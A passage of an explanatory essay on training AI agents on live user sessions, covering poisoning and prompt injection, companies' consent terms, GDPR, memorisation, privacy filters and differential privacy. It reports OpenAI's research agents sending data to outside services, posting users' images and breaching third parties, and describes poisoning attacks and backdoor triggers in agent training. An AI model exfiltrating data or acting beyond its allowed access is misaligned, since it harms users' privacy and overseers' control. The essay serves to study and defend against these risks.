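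Many sessions have no such fact to check. A program can verify that a parcel arrived, but not whether the agent recommended the right hotel or was swayed by a planted review.

### Removing sessions with injections

The company can also exclude any session in which a detector finds an injection, but general-purpose safety filters are poor detectors. Boisvert and colleagues tried four. Two caught none of the poisoned web records, and the best caught 69% without flagging any clean ones. Even the best filter would have left more than 370 poisoned records, and the attack began to work at about 225.

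On the customer-service records, the filter with the highest detection rate caught 21% of the poisoned records but also flagged half of the clean ones, mainly because they contained addresses and card numbers. False alarms are more tolerable in training than in a live product, since discarding a harmless session inconveniences nobody. But discarding most sessions that involve personal details would leave the agent with little practice at handling orders.

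Purpose-built detectors should do better. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes one that remained accurate when pages contained instructions aimed at the detector. In some cases it became more accurate, apparently because the instructions were a sign of an attack. But even a perfect injection detector would miss an inflated price or a false confirmation, because neither contains an injection.

Excluding attacked sessions from training also repeats the mistake Cursor made when it discarded Composer's broken tool calls. If the company discards a session in which an agent obeyed an injection and leaked a password, the agent gets no penalty. Keeping the session and scoring the leak as a failure would be better, at least when the evidence is clear.

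A hostile outsider could exploit the filter by posting obvious injections in a rival shop's reviews, which could get sessions at that shop removed from the training data. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related weakness in a defence that writes its own rules after observing attacks. An attacker could use a real attack to make the defence adopt a rule that blocked that attack but also stopped the system from working properly.

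Training in simulation avoids some of these problems. In *GPT-Red* (2026), one model plays the attacker and can alter only a set part of the agent's input, such as a comment on a web page or the body of an email. Programmatic checks reward the agent for ignoring the planted instruction and finishing its original task. The trainers know where the attack is and what it was meant to achieve, which a company often doesn't know in a live session. An agent that learns to resist injections in simulation should also produce fewer poisoned records in live use. Regression tests before release add some protection, but they can reveal a backdoor only if they happen to include its trigger.

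### Known cases

No company appears to have publicly reported that a website or hostile users contaminated the training of a released agent. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as writing that every type of trap has "documented proof-of-concept attacks", which show only that an attack can work. The paper itself, however, describes some of the traps as more theoretical.

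Franklin and colleagues do mention one possible near-case. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok identified itself in a way that they think may have come from descriptions of it circulating online. Such descriptions can reach a chatbot through retraining or a web search, but a search affects only the answer it is used for.

There may be no known cases because training web agents on live use is new, and the best-documented example of live training, Cursor's, involves a coding agent that is presumably seldom used for shopping. But a company could also have missed an attack. Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned models did better on their ordinary tasks than before, so a company that monitored only task success would have had no reason to investigate.

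## Have users agreed to it?

A company that keeps poisoned sessions out of its data still needs permission to use the rest. If the developer in the export session has a personal account, the company probably has some form of permission, because the developer accepted its terms and left training switched on. But people often accept terms without reading them, and a session can contain someone else's files.

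### What the companies may use

Anthropic and GitHub both used to leave individual users' sessions out of training. heise online's *Opt-out required* (2025) notes that this had set Anthropic apart from its competitors. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic now trains on the chats and coding sessions of people on its Free, Pro and Max plans if their training setting is on. The change covers only new or resumed sessions, so adding one question to an old conversation could make that conversation available for training.

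Until 2026, GitHub told Copilot customers on every plan that it would not train on their data, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026). Since 24 April that year, its terms have allowed training on individuals' sessions unless they opt out. GitHub lists nearly everything a live training loop needs: prompts, the code around the cursor, suggestions the user accepted or edited, file names, movements through the project, and ratings. It doesn't train on private code that is only stored on its servers, but it may use private code that Copilot reads during a session.

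OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) states that the company may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, and another version of the page adds the tasks people give to Codex. ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser on OpenAI's computers, also takes screenshots to see each web page, except while the user takes over the browser to type a password. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says in one place that the company uses agent sessions to improve its models "unless you have opted out" and in another only "if you've opted in". The instructions tell users how to turn training off, which fits the first description. So does the American privacy policy that took effect in September 2026, as summarised by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

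Google's Gemini assistant has a setting now called Keep Activity. Google (2024) described an earlier version as on by default for adults. When Keep Activity is on, Google may train on prompts, uploaded files and information from connected apps, but not on audio or live video unless the user separately allows it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also lists cookies that hold website logins for the assistant's remote browser among the data Google collects, but doesn't specify whether Google trains on them.

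The choice is harder to find in Antigravity, Google's coding agent. In *How can I completely opt out of the use of my data*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains that they had to accept training at installation and then found only a switch for telemetry, the usage data that software sends to its maker. According to an official-sounding reply in *Data privacy for commercial use*, this switch also stops Google from collecting interactions to improve the service. Users can email Google to ask it to delete what it has already recorded, under terms quoted in *Antigravity data training opt out*.

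Cursor has a setting called Privacy Mode. When it is off, the company may store and train on a user's code, prompts and actions in the editor, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor trains on none of this when the setting is on. The overview doesn't give the default for individual accounts, but Privacy Mode is on by default for team and enterprise accounts, according to a guide by DeleteMe, a privacy company.

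Permission can also pass to a new owner. SpaceX has since bought Cursor and used Cursor data in its Grok 4.5 model. Cursor's terms still let the company "train our models" when ConductAtlas recorded them in September 2026. That phrase covers much more now that Cursor's owner also makes Grok.

The companies differ in whom they exempt and in what happens when somebody has second thoughts:

| Company | Organisations and other exemptions | After a user refuses training | After a user deletes a session |
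|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work, education, government and API customers are exempt | New sessions stay out of training and last 30 days, not five years | It stays out of future training |
| GitHub | Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, as are students and teachers with free Pro plans | Collection stops from that point | Users can ask GitHub to delete their data |
| OpenAI | Business, Enterprise, Edu and API customers are exempt by default | New conversations stay out of training | It disappears within 30 days, or 90 for agent sessions, with exceptions |
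| Google | Work and school accounts may have separate terms | New chats stay out of training and last 72 hours | Any chat that a reviewer has read remains for up to three years |
| Cursor | Team and enterprise accounts start with training off | Training stops while Privacy Mode is on | The overview gives no rule |

### What a refusal leaves in place

None of these terms includes a promise to remove what a model has already learned. GitHub stops collecting data and Anthropic leaves a deleted chat out of the next round of training, but the existing weights stay as they are. A fast training loop also leaves users little time to reconsider. Cursor's cycle takes five hours, so a morning session may already have changed the model by the time a developer turns on Privacy Mode that evening.

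One exception in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) has a similar effect. The company need not delete a conversation that it has already separated from the user's account and stripped of identifying details, if the user was allowing training at the time. These steps protect the user's identity, but the user can no longer withdraw the conversation.

Anthropic also keeps data for much longer if users allow training, for five years instead of the usual 30 days. According to heise online, the company explains that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago, which accounts for about two of the five years. It also argues that keeping consistent data for longer makes models' behaviour more stable, which may account for the rest.

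Sending feedback can override a user's earlier refusal. If someone turns off Google's Keep Activity setting and then sends feedback about an answer, Google may use that feedback, the last 24 hours of chats, and any files or connected-app data in them. It can keep this data for up to three years. OpenAI's European policy likewise allows training on shared content if the user provides feedback. A Claude Code user who uses the /bug command to report a fault sends Anthropic the entire conversation, including code, and Anthropic's *Data policies* allow it to keep the transcript for five years.

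There is a good reason for this, since nobody can investigate a bad answer without seeing it. But few people will guess that complaining about one answer can also share a day's conversations. Explicit feedback is scarce, so trainers particularly want these records.

### Why organisations get better terms

Paying for an account does not by itself exempt a user's sessions from training. Sessions from Claude Max and Copilot Pro+ customers can be used unless the customer opts out. A company's developers, using the same agent on similar code, are exempt because their employer signed a different contract.

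Part of the explanation is legal. When a bank buys an agent for its staff, the bank generally remains responsible for the personal data involved. The AI company handles that data on the bank's behalf and can't simply reuse it for its own purposes. The bank also has a duty of confidentiality to its clients, which a hobbyist usually doesn't have.

Bargaining power probably explains the rest. A bank with 5,000 developers can refuse to buy until the contract rules out training, while a freelancer can only accept the standard terms, change the setting or find another product, and most rival products have similar defaults. Large customers generally get a no-training default, which suggests that many individuals would want one too if they could negotiate. But a bank may have a stronger reason to want one, because its code may be worth far more to a competitor.

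In an organisation, the engineer whose work the AI company records may have little say in whether it is used for training. An administrator can enrol the whole organisation in Anthropic's Development Partner Program, which supplies sessions for training. Cursor's business customers can instead lock Privacy Mode on for everyone, which gives engineers a stronger exemption from training but still leaves the decision to the organisation.

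Staff can also lose the exemption by using a personal account. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) forbids personal Copilot plans for university code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval. GitHub excludes enterprise customers' repositories from training even when a contributor has a personal plan, but many small employers and freelancers' clients aren't enterprise customers.

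### A switch that starts on

In autumn 2025, Anthropic showed its existing users a pop-up about the new terms. TechCrunch described a large black "Accept" button with a much smaller training switch below it, already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning the switch off also allowed training and five years of storage. Anthropic moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October, after which people had to choose before they could continue.

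This was better than changing the terms silently, because everyone who kept using Claude had to see the question. But the design made one answer much easier to give than the other. Two buttons of equal size, with neither selected, would have given Anthropic much better evidence of what its users wanted.

Training on users' chats by default is normal in the industry. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, examined the privacy policies of six American developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. The data could include uploaded files and sensitive details such as health information, and the policies often omitted essential facts about the companies' practices. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) found that most major chatbots still trained on consumers' conversations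 by default.

No company seems to publish the share of its users who opt out of training. The nearest evidence comes from *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support. Of the participants shown a training opt-out, 14% said they had used one in such conversations, compared with 46% for deleting a conversation. These people had more reason than most to guard their privacy. Developers may behave differently, since they are used to settings menus and may have clients to protect.

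Some users who don't opt out of training may not mind it, but others don't know that they can opt out. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that many users may be unaware that companies train on their conversations or that some companies let them opt out.

Suppose 14% of users switch the training setting from its default, whatever that is, and the rest leave it alone. The company gets sessions from 86% of its users if training is on by default, and from 14% if it is off. The users' wishes are the same in both cases, but the company gets sessions from about six times as many people when training is on by default.

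Companies may also lose business by making the choice prominent. In the emotional-support study, people were much less willing to use a chatbot with a training opt-out than one with deletion controls. Some participants didn't understand the opt-out, and others saw training on their conversations as a betrayal. A company that explains its training clearly may therefore lose users that a vaguer competitor would keep.

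Google has been fairly direct about human review of Gemini chats. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes an on-screen warning that people review some saved chats and that users shouldn't enter anything they wouldn't want reviewed. The warning informs users when they can act on it, which a privacy policy rarely does.

A user's refusal also has to stay in effect. In September 2026, ChatGPT users on the forum Hacker News reported finding the training setting back on after an app update or a change of plan. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) collects these reports and notes that several European users did not have this problem. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. Forum posts can't show how often this happens, or whether it is a fault or a misunderstanding, but a company could settle the matter by notifying users whenever their setting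 changes.

### The companies' defence

GitHub has a reasonable case. It announced the change a month in advance, honored existing opt-outs from data collection, and lets people who refuse keep every Copilot feature. It expects the resulting models to write more accurate and secure code for everyone. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, GitHub also promises not to give the data to outside model developers for their own training.

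Having sharing on by default also solves a problem. One developer's sessions make almost no difference to the model they will later use, so someone who would gladly share if everyone else did can refuse and still get nearly all the benefit. If everyone reasoned this way, the company would have few sessions and everyone would have a worse agent. With an opt-in system, mainly enthusiasts would share, and the agent would learn their habits.

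That argument would be stronger if the benefits were larger. Cursor has published gains of only a few per cent from live training on its coding agent, using measures it chose itself. The argument also assumes that people who don't change the setting would agree if they thought about it, but there is evidence against this. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of people surveyed considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated it as more sensitive than the contents of their email and were generally unwilling to trade it for better features.

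Refusing also sometimes has drawbacks. Some connected apps stop working with Gemini when Keep Activity is off, which makes an agent that needs them less useful. Copilot keeps its features, but GitHub offers only one setting for the whole account, as users complained in heise online's *Only with opt-out* (2026). A freelancer with five open-source projects and one confidential client has to share data from all six or none. A setting for each project would protect the client and give GitHub more data from such people.

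Some of those users also asked for a discount in return for their data. A discount would address the problem of people who benefit without sharing, and it wouldn't depend on users overlooking a setting. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, already does something similar. It may collect detailed code data by default from individuals with its non-commercial licence, but generally asks other users for explicit consent. The code editor Zed goes further and commits in its terms to training only on data from customers who opt in. But Zed offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so it probably has less need to collect data.

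GitHub also defends its policy as established industry practice. That may help show that users should expect the policy, but not that they agreed to it. When most companies have the same default, users who dislike it have few alternatives.

### Other people in the session

An agent's session can contain far more about other people than a chat. Suppose the agent in the export session prints the last ten rows of the sales file to check that nothing is missing. The trajectory now contains ten customers' names and purchases. The developer accepted the company's terms, but those customers may never have heard of the company.

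Email raises the same problem. OpenAI's help page gives the example of an agent that reads a user's calendar and recent messages to find a restaurant for a group dinner. The friends' messages then become part of the session. Google acknowledges that Gemini processes other people's personal data when, for instance, a user asks it to summarize an email from a named contact. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company's privacy policy has covered multi-step tasks and connected apps in more detail since July 2026. Anthropic also has a separate policy for people who don't use its products, but people who don't know that an agent has read their email have no reason to look for that policy.

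One person's refusal does little to keep material that several people share out of the training data. Suppose five colleagues are on an email thread, each has an agent that reads it, and each has a 50% chance of having refused training. The thread stays out of the training data only if all five have refused. If their choices are independent, the probability of that is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. The same applies to a private code project with five contributors.

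Companies partly deal with this by making the user responsible. Google asks people to upload only content they have rights to and to respect the rights of others. Somebody who uploads one photograph can realistically do that, but somebody who asks an agent to find an invoice in ten years of email would have to contact everyone whose message the agent might open.

Many users don't check what they share anyway. One participant in a small study, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), had used ChatGPT to answer emails without really checking them for private information. After using a tool that pointed out such details, participants became more careful about what they typed. Users don't get that chance to reconsider when an agent opens the files itself.

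Filters help, and Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI each describe steps to remove or obscure personal or sensitive details before training. But a filter that recognises names and passwords may miss a colleague's unpublished design or a supplier's prices, because nothing in the text marks them as confidential. A stricter approach would exclude whatever the agent read from email and shared documents, and train only on its actions and the user's replies. The replies could still repeat private details, and the model would learn less because the training data would leave out what the agent was responding to.

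### Consent and legitimate interest in Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent. Consent has to be specific, informed, freely given and expressed through a clear action. The regulation's preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. A user who leaves on a training setting that is on by default therefore hasn't consented in this sense.

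Companies mostly rely on legitimate interest rather than consent, so they don't have to ask first. OpenAI, Google and GitHub name it as their ground for using European users' data to improve or develop models, and those users then have a right to object. Google asks for consent before it uses audio and live recordings to improve its services, so asking is evidently possible.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, explained how this ground applies to AI in its Opinion 28/2024. A company has to identify a lawful and real interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and show that people's rights and interests don't outweigh it. The Board didn't approve or forbid any particular kind of training. Regulators have to apply the test case by case.

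The second step turns the dispute about simulation into a legal question. If a company could build an equally good agent with simulated environments and volunteers, it would struggle to argue that it needs everyone's sessions. Composer 2 made large gains without using customers' reactions as a reward, which supports that objection, but the gap that Zhou and colleagues measured between simulated and real users supports the company's case. A regulator would have to decide how much worse an agent would be if it were trained without customers' data, and no company has published that comparison.

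The last step depends partly on what people reasonably expect. According to the Board, a company can't show that people expect something merely by having met its duty to inform them, so a paragraph in a privacy policy isn't enough. Someone who clicks thumbs-down probably expects the company to examine the answer, but may not expect it to train a model on a screenshot of their inbox. The people who wrote the emails have even less reason to expect that.

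The company can strengthen its legal case by protecting people better than the law requires. The Board's examples include an unconditional right to opt out and a reasonable delay between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to use their rights. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves almost no delay, which keeps its data fresh but could weaken its legal case in Europe.

Data about people's health, religion and political views has stronger protection. A company can't use it on the basis of legitimate interest alone. It also needs a special exception, such as the person's explicit consent. This is a serious problem for agents that read email, because they will eventually open a message about somebody's illness.

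The best-known European disputes have concerned public posts. In August 2024, Ireland's regulator took the social network X to court for training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts, under a setting that X had turned on by default. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected since May. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis for the training. Training on public posts is much easier to justify than training on private working sessions. No European court seems to have ruled on training an agent on such sessions.

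The United States has no comparable federal law. King and colleagues relied mainly on California's privacy act, which applies in only one state.

The European rules may soon become more favourable to training. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on a package of amendments. A new Article 88 bis would explicitly let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains, though people would keep the right to object. Companies could have sensitive data in their training material only if they had collected it incidentally, and they would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

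White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the existing definition of personal data would also stay. But data with names replaced by codes would no longer count as personal for a recipient who couldn't identify the people it describes. A company that bought sessions in this form might therefore escape the rules, although the content of people's files in an agent's session often identifies them even without their names.

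Critics and supporters disagree about how much Article 88 bis would change. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make nearly any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including data about people who were never customers. KIberblick reads it more narrowly, as putting into law what many companies already do while still requiring them to weigh their interests against people's rights. KIberblick's reading seems closer to the text, since legitimate interest includes that weighing. But noyb is right that the right to object adds no protection, because people already have it.

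None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two institutions then have to negotiate a common text. Until that text becomes law, companies that train on Europeans' sessions still have to meet the existing test.

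## What can leak once sessions are used for training?

A company with a sound legal basis for training can still expose the contents of people's sessions. In the export session, the agent might print ten customers' names and purchases. Those rows then go into a stored log, may appear on a reviewer's screen, pass through the systems that train the next model, and may end up in its weights. Different people could access them at each point.

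### Logs and reviewers

The log holds the rows word for word. For as long as the company keeps it, which may be years, a thief could steal it, a careless employee could expose it, or a court could order the company to hand it over. The company also makes a cleaned copy for training, may send another copy to the model that scores the session, and probably backs up all of them. Data can also leak without an outside attack, as when Meta's recordings of its own staff became visible across the company.

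People also read some sessions to check the automatic scores and investigate complaints. If reviewers read one session in 1,000, chosen at random, there is a 39% chance ($1-0.999^{500}$) that they read at least one of a developer's 500 sessions. Many of those sessions may show the same customers' data.

### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

Training systems used to do little more than read a record and adjust the weights. In reinforcement learning with tools, an agent reads the record and then acts, so it can send out what it has read if its tools can reach the internet.

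On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Most of the data had not come from users, but in 53 instances identified by then, agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites with unlisted links. Such images are hard to find without the link, though anyone who has it can open them.

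Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, calls this the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data. She reports that the images came from users who had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says these users had agreed to training, which is true only if leaving a default setting on counts as agreement.

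*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the agents apparently found the images in OpenAI's own training data, so they didn't have to extract them from a model's memory. This kind of leak can therefore happen before a model has learned anything from the data.

OpenAI worked with the hosting sites to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest. It would not say when its agents had posted them or whether they showed real people, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. It also did not name the sites. Oreskovic could not establish whether the leak was connected to the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes that intrusion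 as the most severe activity of this kind it has found. Most reports count 53 leaked images, but the Brussels Times notes that the number could mean 53 users, some with several images each.

No later disclosure appears to have changed the figure or answered these questions. Fifty-three is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI gave it as a count to date. The search was far from complete, and staff were still working backwards through the records month by month.

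Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI removes account details before training and says it can't link the leaked images back to accounts. This protects users from curious employees, but presumably also prevents OpenAI from telling the affected users what happened.

The leak came before OpenAI added new safeguards, and its frontier training no longer has live internet access, which should prevent another leak this way. Business customers' data would have been in the training systems only if an administrator had opted in. But even in ordinary use, a company's own agent could plausibly reveal sensitive information while carrying out an instruction, Conrad Stosz of the research group Transluce told Mills.

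### Why a model can repeat a rare string

Information in a model's weights could reach anyone who uses the model. When a model learns by imitation, training raises the probability it gives to each token of the example. The model can learn general patterns that help it predict ordinary prose or code, but a random access key has no pattern, so the model can raise the key's probability only by memorizing it.

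Suppose the key has 16 characters, each with 16 possible values. A model that has learned only the format gives the correct key a probability of $1/16^{16}$, or about $5\times10^{-20}$. It can do better only by storing the characters. If training raises the probability of each correct character to 96%, the model will complete the whole key 52% of the time when given the text that preceded the key.

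A model is more likely to leak text that appears many times in its training data, and agent sessions repeat a lot of text. An agent may read the same settings file at the start of every session, so a key in that file could enter the data 500 times from one developer. Removing duplicate sessions wouldn't help much, because the rest of each session is different.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of its training data a model can reproduce. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its training data. A million times, they gave it only the markers that come before a user's message and let it write what the user might say. They then compared the results with the 939,000 examples that the model had learned to imitate.

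Many of the results were very close to real training examples, and some were identical. The usual measure, which compares text character by character, missed most of this. In one case the model reproduced a multiple-choice question and its solution but changed some of the wrong options. The match scored 0.70 on characters, below the usual threshold of 0.9, but 0.99 on meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching undercounts what they could extract by at least a factor of ten.

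A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 930,000 extracted examples did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, though it scored 0.50 instead of 0.66 on following exact instructions. So someone who trains a model on another model's answers may also be training partly on data from that other model's users.

The right measure depends on the secret. A card number with one wrong digit is useless to a thief, so character matching suits card numbers and passwords. But it would miss a paraphrase that reveals an unreleased product design.

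This attack works directly only on open models, because companies that host their own models don't normally let users control those markers. Barbero and colleagues warn that users might be able to imitate the markers. They also found that models were more likely to reproduce examples that resembled earlier training data, so a private file unlike anything else in the data may be less likely to leak. No one appears to have published an attempt to extract customers' sessions from a commercial agent.

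A model that refuses to recite a text may still contain it. *Memorization* (2025) tested how much of several books Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce. The version trained to follow instructions reproduced almost nothing. After further training on at least 500 samples, it reproduced noticeably more of five books, including about 90% of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, but showed no clear improvement on four others. Although famous books appear in training data far more often than a company's sales file would, the company still can't conclude from a refusal that the model no longer contains a password.

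### Does reinforcement learning memorise less?

The policy-gradient rule changes the probability of the agent's actions, $a_t$. The rows of the sales file are part of the state, $s_t$, which the agent reads, so the rule doesn't directly make the agent more likely to write them. The rows become part of an action only if the agent repeats them, for example in its report to the developer.

Imitation offers similar protection if the trainers exclude what the agent read from the text it learns to produce. It offers much less when the agent learns to produce the user's own work, as in Tencent's Echo, which learned from the code that programmers left in place.

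*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that a model trained by imitation has to absorb everything in an example, and hypothesizes that only a fraction of this helps with the task. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and gets a sparser but cleaner signal from the reward. If the reward depends only on whether the developer committed the code, it conveys at most one bit per session, while the access key above contains 64 bits.

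Like the reward, the user's request comes from outside the model, and in a live session so do the files. Barbero and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to reproduce the requests it was trained on. They studied Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public questions with known answers. Among 100,000 samples from the model, they found some training questions word for word.

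They also measured how likely the model was to produce each question before and after training. For some questions, the probability rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, or from about once in 100 billion samples to about once in 100,000. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising and don't know the mechanism. One possibility is that models often restate a question while reasoning about it, which makes the question part of the action.

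These results don't show whether imitation or reinforcement learning makes a model memorise more, because the experiments on each used different models and data. A fair test would put the same invented keys into the same sessions, train one copy of a model with each method and try to extract the keys from both copies. No one appears to have published such a test on agents' trajectories.

The slogan "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes" compares reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of imitation. It doesn't settle the question either, because it is about how well models handle new problems, and it may be wrong even about that. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that imitation generalised as well as reinforcement learning when it used the same total number of attempts, and better when the data were also carefully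 mixed.

### Filtering names and secrets

To remove private details before training, OpenAI uses a version of its Privacy Filter, a small language model that labels each piece of a text. In an example from OpenAI, the filter replaces a man's name, address and telephone number with labels such as "private_person". It chooses labels based on the surrounding words, so it can recognise details that a fixed list of names would miss.

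Even so, OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool". Its F1 score on specialised material rose from 54% to 96% only after further training on that kind of material. F1 combines the share of private details that the filter finds with the share of flagged items that are really private. If both are 96%, the filter misses one private detail in 25, so a million sessions with five private details each would still contain 200,000 of them after filtering. Adapting the filter to a hospital's or a bank's records also requires labelled examples, and someone may have to read private data to produce them.

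Secrets are hard to filter out of code because they can look like harmless text. A string of 40 random-looking characters could be the password to a payment system or the label of a saved version of the project. Removing every such string damages many harmless files, but keeping the ambiguous ones lets some passwords through.

Removing only some copies of a secret can be worse than removing none. Suppose a filter hides a database password in the settings file but misses it in the agent's next command. A model trained to imitate that command can't copy the password from earlier in the session, so it is more likely to memorize it.

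Privacy Filter works on text, so another program must first read the words in a screenshot, and it may miss small or partly hidden ones. A photograph can also identify a person without showing a name. Even in plain text, the details left after filtering can identify someone, as in "the only vet on the island". Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that its anonymised data might still contain identifying information.

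### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the finished model, whatever the record contains, so unlike a filter, it doesn't depend on detecting what is private.

Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Let $M$ be a training method that uses some randomness, and let $S$ be any set of models that it might produce. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$,

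$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can raise the probability of any result. The second parameter, $\delta$, allows a small exception to this limit and should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. If both are zero, a record has no effect on the result, so the model can't learn from it.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular session was in the training data, and then examines the finished model. If $\delta$ is negligible, the attacker's confidence can rise at most to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$:

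| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in the odds | Attacker's greatest possible confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits, and real attackers will usually fall short of them. But a company that advertises differential privacy with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 is guaranteeing very little.

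The usual method calculates each record's effect on the weights separately and shrinks any effect above a set size. It then adds the effects together, along with random noise large enough to hide any one of them. A habit that 10,000 developers share will still have a noticeable effect on the weights, but one developer's password should not.

The noise also hides what small groups have in common. If only 12 blind developers use an agent, the noise may hide their shared preferences along with their private details. Larger batches reduce this problem because the same noise is spread over more records. With 100,000 records per batch instead of 1,000, the noise in the average is a hundredth as large.

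Training a whole model this way makes it much less capable. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. Google said its abilities were comparable to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Live training should reduce a model's abilities less, because it only adjusts a model that is already capable.

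However, live training adds to the privacy loss each time it uses a person's data. Suppose a developer contributes to each of 144 checkpoints in 30 days, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 each time. Adding these values gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 14.4. A tighter calculation that allows an extra $\delta$ of one in a million gives about 7.8, which is still a weak guarantee.

The company also has to decide what counts as one record. If it protects each session separately, a password that appears in 500 sessions gets much weaker protection. It can limit each person's total contribution instead, but the same email thread may still enter the data through five colleagues' agents.

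Differential privacy only limits what the trained model can reveal about its training data. It doesn't protect the session logs or keep reviewers from reading them, and it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from posting the images. No company appears to have said that it uses differential privacy to train an agent on live use.

### Training on the user's device

Another approach, federated learning, leaves the session data on the user's device. The company sends the model to each device, which calculates an update from that data and returns only the update. Google has used this method for word suggestions in its Gboard phone keyboard.

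Training on the device suits a keyboard much better than a large agent. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training it needs even more memory. Most agents' models therefore run on the company's servers, which have to receive the sales file before the agent can fix the export. Training on the device would keep the session private only if the agent also ran there.

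The updates can leak information too, because each is calculated from somebody's data. Researchers have reconstructed training images from such updates. A company can reduce this risk by combining many people's updates before it looks at them and adding the noise that differential privacy requires. But if it never sees the sessions, it will find it much harder to trace a poisoned one to a hostile website.

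Limiting how much of the model can change may be more practical. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* is, as its title suggests, about training very few numbers. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers hold 208 bits, so no attacker could extract more than about three of the 64-bit keys from the update. Nobody seems to have shown that such a small change could teach an agent what its users want, and a larger one would leave more room for secrets. Giving each person a separate model, as in some of OpenClaw-RL's experiments, would keep one user's secrets out of another's model, but users would no longer benefit from each other's sessions.

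### Deleting a session

Deleting a session's log doesn't remove its effect on the weights. The company can't simply subtract that effect, because each weight is the result of many updates, and each update depended on the ones before it.

With a fixed dataset, the company could remove a deleted session's influence by retraining from an earlier checkpoint, as it might after a poisoning attack. That is not enough in a live training loop, because people produced the later sessions while using agents that had already learned from the deleted session. To remove every trace, the company would also have to discard everyone's later sessions.

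A cheaper method, often called unlearning, trains the model further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text. But the Llama experiment suggests that a model can retain text it no longer recites, and that more training can bring some of it back. The company also can't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded, or models that others have trained on the original model's answers.

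Differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ helps here, because the model would have been nearly the same without the session. A delay before training, which the European Data Protection Board suggests, would also help, because a user could delete a session before the model trained on it. But if Cursor waited two weeks, it would be training a model up to 67 checkpoints ahead of the one that produced the session.

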